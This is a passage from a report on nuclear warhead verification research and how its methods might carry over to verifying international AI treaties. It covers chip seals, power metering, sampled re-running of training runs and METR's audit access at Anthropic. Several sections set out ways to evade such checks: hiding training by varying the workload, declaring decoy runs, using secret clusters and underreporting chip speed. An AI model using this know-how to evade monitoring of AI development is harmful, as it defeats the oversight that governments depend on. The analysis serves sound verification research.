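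A temporary group disperses once it has written its report, so some governments have proposed a standing group of scientific and technical experts. The obvious precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in 1976 on detecting nuclear tests by their seismic waves. When governments negotiated the test-ban treaty of 1996, they could draw on two decades of shared data and trials. A similar group on warheads could keep Russian, Chinese and non-weapon-state specialists working together even when their governments would not negotiate. But it would need those governments' consent to start, and the American and Russian votes in December 2025 against even another temporary group are a bad sign.

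UNIDIR has brought together an Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The panel will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation has worked on how to negotiate verification. Mayhew and colleagues ran the workshop behind their 2026 report and a tabletop exercise that simulated talks on verifying warheads. The exercise focused especially on training people from countries without nuclear weapons. They found that good technology is not enough to secure agreement, because law and domestic politics also shape what each side can accept. Their advice, some of it from former negotiators, covers careful wording, finding common ground and building personal relationships with the other side. A simulation cannot reproduce the pressure of a real negotiation, but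 it can teach diplomats what to ask for before they agree to inspection terms such as a 75-minute visit.

They also urge governments to record what past negotiators learned, so that new negotiators don't have to relearn it. This is becoming urgent, since a diplomat who was 35 when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 is now 70.

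## Has the research brought disarmament closer?

So far there is little sign that it has. The public record contains no case of a state cutting its arsenal because of the joint research, or of inspectors from a non-weapon state attending the dismantlement of a real warhead. The research has made it normal for states with and without nuclear weapons to work on verification together, and a future treaty could use some of the procedures. But since the end of the Cold War, a lack of verification has seldom been the main obstacle to cuts.

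### A laboratory for disarmament or for diplomacy?

In 2007, Margaret Beckett said Britain should be a "disarmament laboratory" and wanted it to lead in practical work as well as in thinking. In 2019, Plant asked whether it had become one or was "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament".

Plant had other reasons for doubt besides the research's usefulness to ministers whose own MPs disliked nuclear weapons. Britain had cut its arsenal repeatedly but had let nobody verify the cuts. The only nuclear arms agreement it belonged to was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so it had no treaty commitment that the new methods could verify. The programme was also small, at an estimated £2–3 million a year. Plant put this at less than 0.01% of government spending on nuclear weapons, but his own figure for that spending, more than £40 billion over a decade, makes it about 0.06%. The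 programme had not involved the military unit that carries out Britain's existing arms-control commitments.

Plant expected the research to become more important to British diplomacy because the government felt it had little room left to cut its nuclear arsenal. Britain keeps at least one armed submarine at sea at all times, and it apparently wants to be able to hit a target behind Moscow's missile defences. It could still offer research to the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

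Plant also noticed that the Quad had changed what it promised to produce from its LETTERPRESS exercise. In 2016 the four countries spoke of a "model verification protocol", which would have been close to a draft of treaty rules. By 2018 they were offering "model verification strategies", and they had published no detailed report of the exercise. Plant wondered whether Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the vaguer wording. But he grants that strategies may have been the more realistic goal, so the change is weak evidence of bad faith.

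Overall, he gave Britain a "mixed scorecard". It knew more than in 1998 and deserved praise for working with non-nuclear-weapon states, but two decades of low spending had not given it a practical capability.

Later events have mostly supported his doubts. In 2019 Britain planned to reduce its stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 the government dropped that plan and raised the ceiling to 260. It also stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and its deployed warheads and missiles, a policy it restated in 2025, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. A government preparing for inspections would have little reason to become more secretive, although Britain could still declare those numbers confidentially to treaty partners.

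Plant's recommendations aimed to tie the research to British policy. He wanted the government to explain what kinds of future agreement the research was for, and under what political conditions it might include its own weapons in one. He also suggested collecting all non-secret results in one place and funding university research, as the United States does at about $5 million a year. His most demanding proposal was to plan for inspectors when designing the next British warhead and the buildings where staff will assemble and dismantle it. That warhead could remain in service into the last quarter of this century, so a design that ignores inspectors could make inspection harder for decades.

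He suggested that Norway, Sweden and Finland make their cooperation depend on steps like these. Otherwise, they risked giving "diplomatic cover" to weapon states that did not share their aims.

### The charge that research replaces disarmament

Critics accuse the weapon states of taking credit for research instead of cutting their arsenals. They also make the separate accusation that these states treat unsolved technical problems as a reason to wait.

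The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington research institute, observed that nuclear-armed governments would order research on how to inspect weapons but were reluctant to have their officials examine "political-security issues". This supports the suspicion about credit. Research on seals and detectors commits a government to nothing, but studying what would have to change before it could live without nuclear weapons might produce an unwelcome answer.

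*Constructing verification* (2022), which the British political scientist Nick Ritchie wrote for UNIDIR's book on the ban treaty, gives the fullest argument about making disarmament wait for verification. As the book's editor, Pavel Podvig, summarizes it, people who put technical checks first tend to picture disarmament as a contest between adversaries, in which nuclear weapons remain valuable and everyone might cheat. In that view, disarmament must wait for checks that nobody can evade. Presenting verification as purely technical and impartial is therefore "a political move", because it makes people doubt that disarmament is feasible. Ritchie thinks technical procedures work best in support of cooperation and consultation.

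Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian make a related case in the same book. Philippe knows the technology from leading the experiment with the steel and aluminium cubes. He and Mian trace the emphasis on technical checks to the Cold War, when American officials wanted a remedy for their distrust of the Soviet Union. They urge the ban treaty's members to offer their own path instead of waiting for the nuclear-armed states. They argue that a country that really gave up its weapons would have to rewrite its laws, budgets and military plans, mostly in public, and could also legally require its citizens to report violations.

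This argument is persuasive for a country that is giving up nuclear weapons altogether, but less so for one that is cutting its arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 1,000. That country would keep its weapons laboratories, budgets and secrecy, and its rivals would still want to count the remaining warheads. A duty to report violations also offers little reassurance in a country that jails people for speaking out.

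Non-weapon states have mostly asked for more verification. In 2025 South Africa objected to governments that study inspections without submitting anything to them. It told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that it was "regrettable that little progress" had followed the promises made in 2000 and 2010 to put surplus weapons material under IAEA verification. Some weapon states had taken such material back.

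In January 2025, the co-chairs of the ban treaty's working group went further. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, they reported that "verification should be kept as simple as possible" and that inspectors would not need secret information about weapons. If they are right, total disarmament could proceed without a perfect information barrier. But their approach concentrates on controlling plutonium and uranium, so it depends on an honest declaration, as Podvig's scheme does.

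The British government, at least, has rejected the argument that disarmament must wait until this research is complete. In 2025 it joined Norway, Sweden, Germany, Japan and others in a statement on making disarmament irreversible. They said that efforts to understand irreversibility, like transparency and verification, were "not an end in themselves" and that states did not have to complete them before starting to disarm. Britain gave up nothing by signing, but other governments can cite the statement if a British minister ever blames delay on the state of the technology.

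### The case for starting early

Defenders of the research answer that verification methods take so long to develop that governments must start before they need them. British scientists started in 2000, and nobody yet has an information barrier that both a host and its inspectors would trust on a real warhead. If two governments agreed next year to dismantle warheads, they would have to choose between weak checks and a long delay.

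A lack of trusted equipment has already limited what treaties can do. Plant gives the example of New START's simple radiation detectors, which would be inadequate for a treaty that covered stored warheads.

The need for better verification also grows as arsenals shrink. An essay on citizens' role in verification, published by the Los Alamos Study Group (LASG) in New Mexico, argues that existing techniques were good enough for treaties that cut arsenals to a few per cent of their size, but that technology alone could not safeguard a treaty aiming at zero. This supports both sides of the argument, because it leaves governments no technical excuse for refusing the earlier cuts and gives researchers good reason to work now on the later ones.

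The other benefit is that officials learn what the other side can and cannot accept. Norwegian participants told Plant that the visit to an unhelpful British host in 2010 was a turning point, because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real. A sceptic could reply that Britain had taught its partners to accept British restrictions, and both could be true. Still, negotiators who think every refusal is an excuse will probably demand things they cannot get.

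In the first years of the British–Norwegian project, outsiders worried that it might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Plant considers it a success that such cooperation now seems unremarkable. At the Vienna workshop that Mayhew and colleagues organized, 25 people from every UN regional group, including citizens of both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, could spend three days practising how to negotiate warhead inspections.

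### When was verification the obstacle?

Past cases give the defence only partial support.

| Case | Was a lack of verification the obstacle? |
|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Partly: governments could not agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests |
| Nuclear weapons on surface ships, 1991–92 | No: Washington and Moscow promised to remove them without any inspections |
| South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, 1990s | No: South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, and the other three returned Soviet warheads to Russia |
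| Treaty to end production of bomb material, since 1995 | Not mainly: talks have never begun, and Pakistan objects that existing stocks would be exempt |
| New START, 2020–2026 | No: the two sides had agreed on inspections and used them for years, then let the treaty lapse |

The lack of inspections did not prevent the promised removals from ships, but it left other countries less sure that both sides had carried them out. Patton and Podvig (2025) explain in *Verification Without a Treaty* that outsiders can be certain the United States kept its word, because its military planning and purchasing are open to view. They think Russia probably did too, but with much less confidence.

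The United States has dismantled more than 12,000 warheads since 1994 without a treaty requiring anyone to observe the work. Britain and France have also dismantled retired warheads.

However, these were the easy cases. The American warheads were surplus, South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons entirely, and the three former Soviet republics had inherited weapons they decided not to keep. The United States still had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in 2023, not counting retired ones. Before cutting deeply into that stockpile, it would want to know that Russia and China were not secretly keeping more. Verification could well become the obstacle then, but disarmament has not reached that stage.

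The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because nobody has shown that any government would have cut more warheads if it had done less research. Britain reduced its arsenal and carried out research at the same time for two decades, and when the government raised its warhead ceiling in 2021, it did not give a lack of inspection methods as the reason.

The warning that verification can be used as an excuse has a current example, although it concerns nuclear tests, not warheads. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the test-ban treaty "unverifiable". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, argued that the treaty's monitoring cannot enforce a ban on all explosions, however small.

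He has a point about very small explosions, which are hard to detect from far away. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help settle such cases, but they cannot start until it enters into force. Nine countries, including the United States, are holding that up by not ratifying it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). The United States is therefore complaining about a weakness it helps to maintain. Warhead researchers should expect the same treatment, because opponents of a treaty could cite any honest paper on a detector's limits.

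### What has changed in practice

The foreign visitors Plant records at a real dismantlement came from another nuclear-weapon state, the United States. Between 2000 and 2005, American scientists took part in two measurement campaigns at Burghfield while Britain was dismantling warheads there. Plant deduces that these must have been Chevaline warheads, which Britain had retired in the 1990s. The Americans had a rare chance to try their detectors on another country's weapon.

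Norwegians and Swedes have come closest to a real weapon in the LETTERPRESS exercise, where participants used casings and containers from the WE177, a British bomb withdrawn in 1998. The casings made the handling more realistic but contained no warheads.

Further research could use real warheads. The United States has about 2,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and it dismantled 69 in 2023, down from 354 in 2017. At the 2023 rate, clearing the backlog would take about 29 years. The United States could invite a team from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states to follow one of these warheads through the Pantex plant in closed containers, without negotiating a treaty first. It would need to settle the team's access and equipment, which the exercises were meant to prepare for.

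Mensa, Britain's new facility for assembling and dismantling warheads, is the closest there is to a building changed by the research. In January 2009 the government told Parliament that it would consider, during design and construction, how the facility "might help to facilitate the future verification of weapons dismantlement". Plant calls this much narrower and weaker than what he proposes. The promise came before the main British–Norwegian exercise that June, so the exercise's lessons about seals, walls and covered tools cannot have prompted it. Whether they later influenced the design is not public.

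The research has influenced later research more than it has disarmament. By 2016 the British programme was assessing how different kinds of inspection would affect security at British sites. Plant interprets this as a hint of more serious preparation. Other scientists have examined the published design of the British–Norwegian information barrier, but the design did not become central to later work.

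### The politics of late 2026

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

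In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022. Viet agreed that the sentence on Iran was a very important reason but said there were also difficulties with other parts of the text. Under either explanation, better ways of inspecting warheads would not have prevented the deadlock.

These methods are less likely to be used soon because nuclear-weapon states are expanding their arsenals or could do so. China is adding warheads, and France has announced that it will do the same. Now that New START has ended, the United States and Russia could each put hundreds more warheads on their existing missiles and aircraft. A state that is building up its forces has little reason to let outsiders into its weapons plants, and its rivals are less likely to retire weapons whose dismantlement it might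 have observed.

The five weapon states still talk. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of the governments has said publicly what they discussed. American officials have also described quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and a small nuclear explosion that the United States says China carried out in 2020. CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's test sites or weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed any. The three-way summit in Shenzhen in November produced a promise of dialogue but no timetable.

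None of these contacts is a negotiation about dismantling warheads, so the methods for following a pit through a plant will probably not be needed soon, but others could be. If American and Chinese experts visited each other's test sites, they would need rules for managed access and would face the same arguments about covered equipment and prohibited rooms that the Norwegians and British had. A limit on all warheads, including those in storage, would require the counting and custody procedures that the Quad rehearsed at the former bomber base, even if no state dismantled any.

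The UN General Assembly voted 170 to 2 for the new expert group, which the United States and Russia opposed. The group's 21 members are due to meet in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029.

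## Which of these methods carry over to AI development?

Most of these methods carry over in part. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are trained in data centres that hold thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors could count, seal and sample those chips much as they would containers of plutonium. Checking what the chips have computed without exposing a company's secrets is harder, and the equipment for this is no readier than the information barriers for warheads. The comparison is weakest once a model has been trained, because anyone who has the model file can copy it.

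### What an agreement would check

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thought that enough preparation would make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties no harder than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation included developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, which Baker thought might be feasible, citing concurrent work by Shavit. He also recommended starting with an incomplete system that could grow. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

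An AI agreement would need a rule that inspectors can test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists three things governments would want to know about one another: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. The last matters most but is the hardest to put into a rule. The paper it summarizes, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), therefore uses a limit on the computing in a training run as a stand-in for danger. A state might have to show that no run exceeded the limit, or that its declared chips did only declared work.

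*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible rules, such as testing models for security risks or halting work on a model that is too dangerous to manage. Inspectors would have much the same task under each rule. They would have to find out which models, data and code the large data centres actually used, and then test them. As in the larger warhead partnerships, they would check that the declaration is both true and complete.

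The most valuable secret that developers need to protect during such checks is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers also guard their training methods, their data and what customers type into the models. Theft of the weights is in one way worse than theft of a warhead design, because the weights are a finished product that needs only chips to run, whereas building a warhead from a stolen design still requires plutonium.

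Even the size of a training run may be secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material. A limit on computing would require companies to declare something about how much they use. As with the plutonium ratio, declaring only whether the figure is above or below a threshold would reveal much less than declaring the figure itself.

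The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal verification scheme would show that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The table sets out how the warhead methods might contribute to such a scheme.

| Warhead method | Closest equivalent for AI | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access to a plant | Escorted visits to a data centre | The declared building and chips are there | Visitors cannot see what the chips compute |
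| Tags and seals | Numbered chips in sealed server cases | Nobody has moved or opened the declared chips | It misses chips that nobody declared |
| Information barrier | A trusted computer that repeats parts of the training and reports pass or fail | The company's record of the run is accurate | Both sides have to trust the computer |
| Evidence for initialization | Fingerprints of the data centre's traffic, taken during the run | The record is of work the data centre really did | It misses work done earlier or elsewhere |

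### Visits, seals and power meters

Visits are the most ready for use of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says data centre inspections could be deployed now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Stricter versions are further off. The highest level of assurance in an earlier scheme by Brundage and colleagues included short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and they considered that level not yet feasible.

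Baker thought that governments could accept visits, since nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But a visit to a data centre proves less than a visit to a weapons plant. The inspectors at Kjeller could infer where the pit was from their radiation sweeps, whereas a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

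Seals and serial numbers carry over more directly because chips, like pits, are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers of chips in randomly chosen racks with the declaration, and check the seals to see whether anyone had opened a case since the last visit. They would also have to account for chips that had broken and been replaced. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server cases among the equipment still to be designed.

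Custody is easier if there are fewer buildings to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares the methods in eight earlier proposals, bases its own scheme on moving chips into monitored facilities. This resembles Podvig's idea of a closed segment for dismantling warheads. The chip scheme would demand more of the AI industry, though, because most of those chips do ordinary commercial work.

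A chip's electricity use gives some indication of what it is doing, which a seal cannot show. When thousands of chips train one model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect this rhythm in a data centre whose operator claimed only to be running finished models. Their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

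Of eight ways tested to hide a training run, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

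These results are promising for an instrument that has no access to a model or its data, but it should be tested in a real data centre, against someone actually trying to cheat, before anyone relies on it. A power meter can reveal that training is going on but not what the model is learning, much like a detector that can recognize plutonium but can't tell a warhead from a lump of the metal.

### Re-running a sample of the training

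To find out more, inspectors need a computer that processes the secret data and shows them only the result. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, which could check a company's record of a training run by repeating parts of it.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips manage 4 × 10¹⁹, and the run takes

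10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

During the run, the company saves the model's state at regular intervals, along with the training data used between saves. This might divide the run into 10,000 segments of about four minutes each. Once the company can no longer change the record, the inspectors choose some segments at random. For each one, the trusted computer loads the state saved at the start of the segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the state saved at the end. The inspectors see only whether the two match.

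If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all genuine is about 0.95⁵⁹, or 5%. Inspectors who repeat those 59 segments, which make up 0.6% of the run, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do that in 17 days. If a smaller share of the segments were false, finding one would take much longer.

| Share of the record that is false (illustrative) | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of finding one | Time on 1,000 trusted chips |
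|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 17 days |
| 1% | 294 | 85 days |
| 0.1% | 2,588 | About 2 years |

Sampling is therefore good evidence that most of a run went as declared, but it could easily miss a few minutes of training on prohibited data. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their methods could test a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one that covers all of it.

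The calculation also assumes that the trusted computer never makes a mistake. Large groups of chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same work, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating as the plutonium limit. A cheat could also write code or choose data to fool a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

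Trusting the computer is at least as hard as trusting Britain and Norway's information barrier was. After a check, the machine has held the model's weights, so the company will not want to let the inspectors take it away. If the company keeps it, the inspectors cannot be sure that it will give true results next time. Random selection would help here too, if the inspectors could choose which of several identical machines to use and which unused ones to take apart. But Kowitt and colleagues could build their warhead instrument from about 500 simple components, and Kütt and Glaser could use a chip from the 1970s. Neither could repeat even four minutes of frontier training, so inspectors of AI development have to trust modern chips with billions of transistors.

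Cryptography may eventually remove the need for a trusted machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with several academic researchers, describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that this model produced a given response. It uses a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof called a zkSNARK. The developers suggest that such proofs could help verify requirements on the pace of AI development.

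Computing overhead is the main obstacle. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve covers responses from a finished model, but if proving a training run had the same overhead, the proof for the 29-day run would need as much computing as 70 or more further runs. Repeating 59 segments would need far less. The proof also shows only that the response came from the model the provider committed to, so inspectors would still have to find out what that model was.

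### Is the record the real one?

The initialization problem remains for AI. A company could give inspectors a truthful record of a harmless training run and hide a dangerous one. Every segment of the disclosed run would reproduce perfectly, just as Torland's plain lump of plutonium would have produced a green light at every stage.

AI inspectors have a defence here that warhead inspectors lack, because they can compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity. If 100,000 chips were busy for 29 days, and the declared run accounts for everything they could have done in that time, there was no capacity left for a second run. One of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification uses trusted chips to test whether the declared work is reproducible, and power meters and other sensors to test whether it adds up to the expected total. A developer that declared a decoy run would therefore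 have to actually carry it out, and would need another data centre for the prohibited run.

The sum is only as accurate as the estimate of how fast the chips could run. If the company in the example reports 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip when the true figure is 4 × 10¹⁴, a quarter of its computation goes uncounted. Over the 29 days that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a substantial secret run. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this kind as a research need.

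A company might also try to write a convincing false record afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes preventing this by placing inspectors' equipment on the link between the data centre and the outside world, where it would compute a timestamped hash of all traffic in both directions. Perry and Zhukov's warhead passport uses the same kind of code, and in both schemes a cheat has to commit to a false account before knowing which parts of it anyone will check. When inspectors later asked about a period, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the traffic.

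AI inspectors would also have an advantage in timing, because they could monitor a new training run from the start, whereas warhead inspectors would first see a warhead after it was built. This does not help with models that already exist when an agreement begins. A company could train a model in secret, bring its weights into the monitored data centre as the supposedly harmless starting point of a declared run, and continue training it there. The record of the declared run would be accurate but would not cover the earlier training.

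### What METR was allowed to see

All these machines are at the research stage, but one AI company has already given access to human evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October it announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now had "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic explained that it could not publish all its safety evidence. The arrangement is a form of managed access in which the evaluators serve as the information barrier by studying the evidence and publishing their conclusions.

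METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. Anthropic provided information including test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future one and figures for training compute, according to a passage from METR's findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

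Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but cannot fill them from the published data, which give a speed-up of 1.9 times in METR's main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 times in others, as Bot Mutiny notes.

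The access did reveal something the public could not have found out. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

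Outsiders have less evidence for judging METR's conclusion than for judging an information barrier's result. Britain and Norway agreed in advance on the calculation behind the green light and published it, so other scientists could look for mistakes. METR's conclusion depends on its own judgment of evidence that others cannot see. Anthropic also controlled what METR could study. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. A treaty would have to stop a host from dropping planned checks.

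The relationship between host and inspector also matters, as the King's College researchers found with their students. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

A committee of the British House of Commons has since tried to see the evidence. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote to the committee's chair on 4 December 2026 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White 2026). "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added. Zero-knowledge tests on warheads have a similar limit, since they convince only the people who take part. The committee would need its own evaluator with the same access,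 or a test whose rules everyone had agreed on beforehand.

### Where the comparison fails

A pit can be in only one place, so once it is in a monitored store, inspectors know that nobody is using it in a bomb. If a company deletes a model in front of inspectors, it may still have another copy, and inspectors cannot use seals to rule this out. Agreements on AI would therefore do better to control training and large-scale use, both of which need a lot of chips, than to verify that a model no longer exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that features built into chips, or devices that monitor the links between them, might eventually show that a model stays contained, with its weights encrypted so that only approved chips can read them. But these measures would have to be in place before anyone could make an unencrypted copy.

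Chips are also harder to verify because they have many uses, whereas weapons-grade plutonium has few and can be identified by its gamma rays. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements and objective standards, but that nothing comparable can detect a potentially harmful AI system in advance. Power metering can help detect training, but it can't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a finished model can do restricted research, inspectors also have to make sure that nobody is using it for that, even where running the model is otherwise permitted.

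There may not yet be enough agreement about what makes AI dangerous for anyone to verify that it is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, observes that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, but this would not establish that it was safe.

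Private firms hold most of the secrets in AI development. A government that opens a weapons plant to inspectors decides which of its own secrets to risk, but under an AI treaty it would be risking those of companies that compete with one another at home and abroad. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the redacted material would give other developers an advantage. The problem is not entirely new. The IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades, and negotiators had to protect commercial secrets there too. Baker and colleagues assume that a government could bind the companies on its territory under an agreement.

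It is much harder to find a precedent for the pace of change in AI. The two gamma-ray peaks that Britain and Norway's device looked for in 2012 will be at the same energies in a century. In AI, better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce what had once taken 10²⁶, and a fixed limit would miss it. METR's finding suggests that an agreement's limits might need revising more than once in the time it takes to negotiate a single amendment. The sampling method would survive such changes better than the threshold, because it tests whether a record is true regardless of the run's size.

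Undeclared sites may be the most serious weakness. Baker found that early nuclear safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to a bomb despite inspections. A hidden data centre could be smaller than the declared ones, since 10,000 chips could complete the run in the example in about 290 days. The hidden site might not even need to complete the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a state that does prohibited research on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a large, apparently compliant training run at a monitored one.

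Tracking chips from the factory would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster from chips made after the tracking began. To find clusters of older chips, inspectors would depend on people. Three of Baker and colleagues' six verification layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing they are.

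*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also studied how states could check one another's compliance with several possible agreements. Its technical and political assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, according to IAPS, a think tank with two contributors to the report. That caution is appropriate, because a state that wants to cheat will look for the least protected route. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false record at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden one.

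## What part could states without leading AI companies play in AI verification?

Research is the easiest part for these states to take on. An engineer in Norway or Australia can design a sealed server case, or try to fool a power meter, without seeing any company's secrets or asking Washington or Beijing for permission. Inspecting the leading states' data centres, or helping to judge the results, would require those states' consent, which they have reasons to refuse and no treaty obliges them to give.

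*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only places where companies develop frontier models. Non-leading states, which host no such developers, cannot regulate a model's development, but they may still influence how companies sell and use it within their borders.

### Access that another government can switch off

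A dangerous model can harm people far from the country that trained it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes governments that fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while "bearing the brunt of its harms". In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction.

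Britain had a similar experience with safety testing. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. The White House reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is a close ally with a well-funded institute, so other countries can expect their access to be at least as fragile.

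States without leading AI companies also have reason to doubt a result that only the leading states or their companies certify. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A joint statement from the United States and China that both were obeying an agreement would be more convincing than a company's word, but other countries would still have to take it on trust, as they do when two nuclear powers inspect only each other.

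On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Komaitis counted more than 30 countries by mid-October. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they propose exploring an international institution that could, among other things, "enable verification". The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), so the call does not yet give inspectors any access.

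### Why the leading states might refuse

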